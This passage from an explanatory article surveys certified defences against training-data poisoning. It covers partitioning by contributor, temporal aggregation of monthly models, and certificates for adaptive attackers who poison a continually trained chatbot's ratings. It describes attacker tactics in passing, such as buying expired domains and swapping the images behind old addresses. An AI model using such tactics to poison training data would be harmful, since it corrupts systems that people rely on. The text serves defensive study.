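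For the warfarin data, this would mean 59 models, one for each contributor. If all of them predicted a dose within the limit, the certificate would cover 59 − 30 = 29 dishonest contributors. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested only random partitions, but their proof also applies to partitions by contributor. However, each model would learn from only one contributor's patients, who may differ from everyone else's, and some contributors may have too few patients to train a model. The defender also has to be sure who submitted each record, because an attacker who can pose as many contributors can again change many models.

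### Limiting when the attacker acts

In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) propose limiting the attacker's time. They describe an attack by its earliness, how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration, the time between the first and last poisoned samples. Within that time, the attacker may add or remove any number of samples. The only restriction is that the attacker cannot give a sample a date outside the attack period.

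The temporal aggregation defence trains a new model in every period, such as a month, on data from the latest period or periods. It then takes a majority vote among the most recent models. With monthly periods, an attack that began three months ago can have affected only the latest three models, even if it produced a million samples. An attack that lasted three months and has since ended can have affected three consecutive models, or a few more if each model uses data from several months.

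Wang and Feizi developed this for classification, but Hammoudeh and Lowd's reduction suggests how to use it for regression. Suppose a defender takes the median of 25 monthly models, each trained on one month of data, and 20 of them predict a value within the limit. The median stays within the limit as long as 13 models do. If the five exceptions are the oldest models, the prediction withstands any attack that began within the last seven months. If they are the five latest, it withstands any attack that began within the last 12, because five of the 12 models affected were already outside the limit.

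The method was tested on classifying about 192,000 news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. A model trained on the latest month alone was right 54% of the time, and using 24 monthly models lowered accuracy only slightly. A sizeable share of the predictions provably withstood any attack that had begun no more than 8 to 11 months earlier, or that had lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. The method required little extra training, since the defender trains one new model a month and reuses the others.

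Older data is less useful when the world changes. Training on the latest 12 months instead of the latest month cut accuracy from 59% to 26% for world news, but raised it from 52% to 62% for travel. The relationship between a patient's characteristics and the right warfarin dose is probably more stable than the news, so old models should remain useful for longer.

Wang and Feizi argue that time reflects the difficulty of an attack better than the number of samples does. This is convincing for an attacker who risks discovery every month, but less so for one who has bought an expired domain and only has to renew it for $60 a year.

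Each date must also apply to the sample's current content. In the image collections that Carlini and colleagues studied, an address may have been listed since 2021 even though the image at that address changed last week. A defender who dates the image by the list would assign a newly poisoned image to an old, supposedly safe period. Wang and Feizi allow the defender to use the date a sample was first seen, which solves this problem if the defender also stores the sample then.

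### Attackers who watch the model learn

Some systems train continually. A chatbot, for example, may keep learning from its users' ratings, so an attacker can see how the model responds to one false rating before choosing the next. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) provides certificates for this situation. It assumes that each new sample is poisoned with a fixed probability ε, and that the attacker knows the current model when choosing a poisoned sample.

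Bose and colleagues' certificate is an upper limit on the attacker's long-run average success, measured for example by the model's error. They derive it from a function λ of the model's coefficients. Suppose that, for every possible model and every sample the attacker could enter, the current error plus the expected change in λ at the next update is at most B. Summed over many updates, the changes in λ cancel except for its first and last values. If λ stays bounded, the average error therefore cannot exceed B in the long run. They use quadratic functions for λ and search for the one that gives the lowest B.

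This certificate requires much more information than a partition does. The defender has to supply ε, the distribution of the clean data and a limit on how extreme a poisoned sample can be. The limit is essential even for estimating a mean. If 5% of the samples are poisoned and the attacker can enter values up to 10 away from the true mean, always entering the most extreme value shifts the estimate by 0.5 on average. With a limit of 1,000, the shift is 50.

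A defender who learns from a stream of new data does not know its distribution in advance, so Bose and colleagues choose the learning rate and other settings using similar datasets. For a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, for instance, they used other pairs of digits. With ε between 1% and 5%, none of the attacks they tried exceeded the certified limit. They calculate certificates only for estimating means and for linear classifiers. Their closest case to regression is a linear model that scores how helpful a chatbot's answers are, but they train it with a classification loss.

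A partition certificate covers an adaptive attacker because it holds for every set of changes up to the certified number, whatever the attacker saw before making them. The exception is a system whose honest users also react to the model, since the attacker can then influence the clean data too. The partition method also needs many separate models, each trained on its own fixed share of the data, so it cannot certify a single model that updates after every sample.
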